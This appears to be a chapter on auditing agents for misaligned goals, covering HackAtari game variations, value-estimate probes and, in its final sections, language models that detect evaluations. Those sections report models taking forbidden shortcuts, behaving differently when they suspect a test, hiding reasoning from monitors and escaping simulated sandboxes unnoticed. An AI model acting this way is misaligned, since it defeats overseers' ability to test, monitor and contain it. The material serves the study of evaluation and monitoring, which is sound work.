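HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Delfosse and colleagues couldn't edit the original code, which is proprietary, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. Most of the changes make a game simpler or only alter its appearance.

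In Pong, for example, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. In the modified version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. Maps of what influenced the agent's choices would not have exposed its reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

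The researchers took ten kinds of agent that had trained only on the original games and tested them on variations of 17 games without further training. To find out whether the changes really made the games easier, they also recruited people. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The final analysis covered 128 people and 15 games. This table compares them with agents trained by two widely used methods, PPO and IMPALA:

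| Game and change | PPO, before and after | IMPALA, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18, −15 | 9, 6 | −15, −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525, 0 | 6,244, 0 | 460, 2,431 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31, 8 | 33, 35 | 18, 36 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836, 0 | 951, 0 | 2,626, 12,192 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391, 4 | 303, 76 | 8, 10 |

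To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score R of an agent that moves at random from each score M:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Measured from a random agent's score, which is about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, PPO's performance fell 85%, IMPALA's fell 10% and people's rose 55%. IMPALA generally handled the changes best of the standard methods, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the modified version added police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

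Making a game easier is useful because it removes the most obvious explanation for a low score, which is that the agent lacks the skill a harder version would require. Lack of skill can't explain why an agent that dodges traffic in Freeway fails to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. The high human scores also help to rule out the possibility that the change left too few points to earn. This was a real concern in Kangaroo because players normally get points for punching monkeys.

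The comparison with people was not entirely even. People always played the variation last and, unlike the agents, could learn as they played, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also started from a much lower level. In Pong, the PPO agent fell from excellent play to roughly the level of a human beginner, but even then it scored only three points less than people did.

A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents as misaligned, but recoloring the paddle and ball probably left the PPO agent unable to recognize them, which is a capability failure. Several agents that received object positions instead of raw pixels played Breakout as well as before, which supports this reading.

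The results in Kangaroo more strongly suggest that agents learned an unintended goal. The player is supposed to reach a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen, but the researchers report that agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. With no enemies left, every agent that worked from object positions scored zero, so failing to recognize the objects is a less likely explanation. To establish that punching monkeys had become a goal, a tester would have to record where the agents go and check whether they are skillfully looking for monkeys or are lost.

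HackAtari also reverses the usual order, training agents on the full game and then testing them on a simplified one. Most of the agents that concern developers train on something simple and then move to the full version, which is normally harder, so some drop in score is expected. As in HackAtari, a developer can make the test easy, in this case by first restoring a missing feature in its easiest form. For the submarine, that could mean a tank that empties slowly and a surface that is always close. If the submarine still explodes, the difficulty of the task is not the cause.

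### Reading an agent's value estimates

Watching what an agent does is slow when there are many options to compare. If its network estimates value, developers can instead change only one feature of a situation and see how the estimate changes.

One example is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a game in which teams take turns choosing heroes before play begins. At the very start of a game, positions differ mainly in which heroes are on each team, so Five's estimate of its chance of winning works as a rating of the two lineups. With only 17 heroes, a computer can rate every possible pair of teams in advance, and OpenAI used such ratings to choose heroes for Five. Berner and colleagues also found from the ratings that Five placed a low value on Earthshaker, a hero that human players rate more highly.

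Five's low estimate for Earthshaker more likely reflects a lack of skill with the hero than a dislike of it. A value estimate predicts the result of the agent's own play, so if Five used Earthshaker's abilities clumsily, it would lose more often with that hero, and a low estimate would be accurate. Five also had no reason to prefer one hero over another except as a means to earn reward. A developer could check by letting the agent play many games with the hero. If it wins about as often as predicted, the estimate reflects its skill. If it wins more often, the estimate is too low, and a draft based on it would keep the agent away from a hero it plays well.

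For the submarine, the developer could compare the network's estimates for two positions that are identical except for the air gauge, which is full in one and nearly empty in the other. If the estimates match, the network probably hasn't learned that low air is dangerous. If the estimate is lower with the nearly empty gauge, the cause could be either the danger or the unfamiliar picture. To help tell which, the developer could change an unimportant part of the display and see whether the estimate falls by a similar amount.

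Value estimates can't replace tests of behavior. In CoinRun, value estimates and behavior pointed to different goals, and many language-model agents have no value network to examine. Developers can also choose what to test by predicting an agent's preferences from its past training targets, as Brown and Young did, but those predictions must also be checked against its behavior.

### Differences that nobody listed

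An audit can only lift the simplifications on its list, and developers can easily overlook side effects such as the submarine's permanently full gauge.

Developers can find missing entries by comparing records from training with records from a small trial in real use. They could train a simple program to predict which source a record came from. If its predictions are accurate, the features it relies on, such as the length of requests or the complete absence of error messages, differ between training and real use. This method misses differences that the records don't capture, and it doesn't show which differences matter. The regret-based search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to choose training levels could also turn up situations that nobody thought to list.

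The tests are also simplified environments, and may leave out the same things the training did. Tests can also become less useful for diagnosis as they are reused. Delfosse and colleagues warn that as HackAtari becomes popular, developers may tune agents to its particular changes. Keeping some test situations out of development reduces this risk.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an Atari agent, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently because of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee these models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was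 being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without this affecting what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's audits. Anthropic used tools that interpret the network's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema notes that this doesn't show how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

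Even a large number of clean trials may provide very little evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it thinks it is in a test, so only the remaining trials count as evidence. If it suspects a test in 43% of 300 clean trials, 171 are left, and the failure rate could be as high as 1.7%. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, only 12 are left, and the failure rate could be as high as 22%.

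Experiments on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test have given mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose that sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

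In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that the results depended on what the agent thought the evaluation measured. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because a prompt that mentions measuring behavior also hints at the objective.

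Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also compared tests with real use, looking at long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of ability might treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore make it look worse than it is, as well as better, so developers can't assume that agents always behave better in tests than in real use.

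More realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real use. The four included Claude Opus 4.1, which is several generations old, and newer models may be better at telling the difference. Developers can also run each scenario with and without a sentence about being tested, as peralice did, to measure how much the sentence changes a particular model's behavior.

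A model's belief that a situation was fake is a poor reason to dismiss its misbehavior in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 was the most prominent case, but they saw similar results in models from other companies.

Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less dependable way to judge its goals. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. AISI estimates that these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't test how often models do this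 unprompted.

Monitoring a deployed agent can catch some of what an audit missed, but monitoring also misses things. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated sequences of actions.
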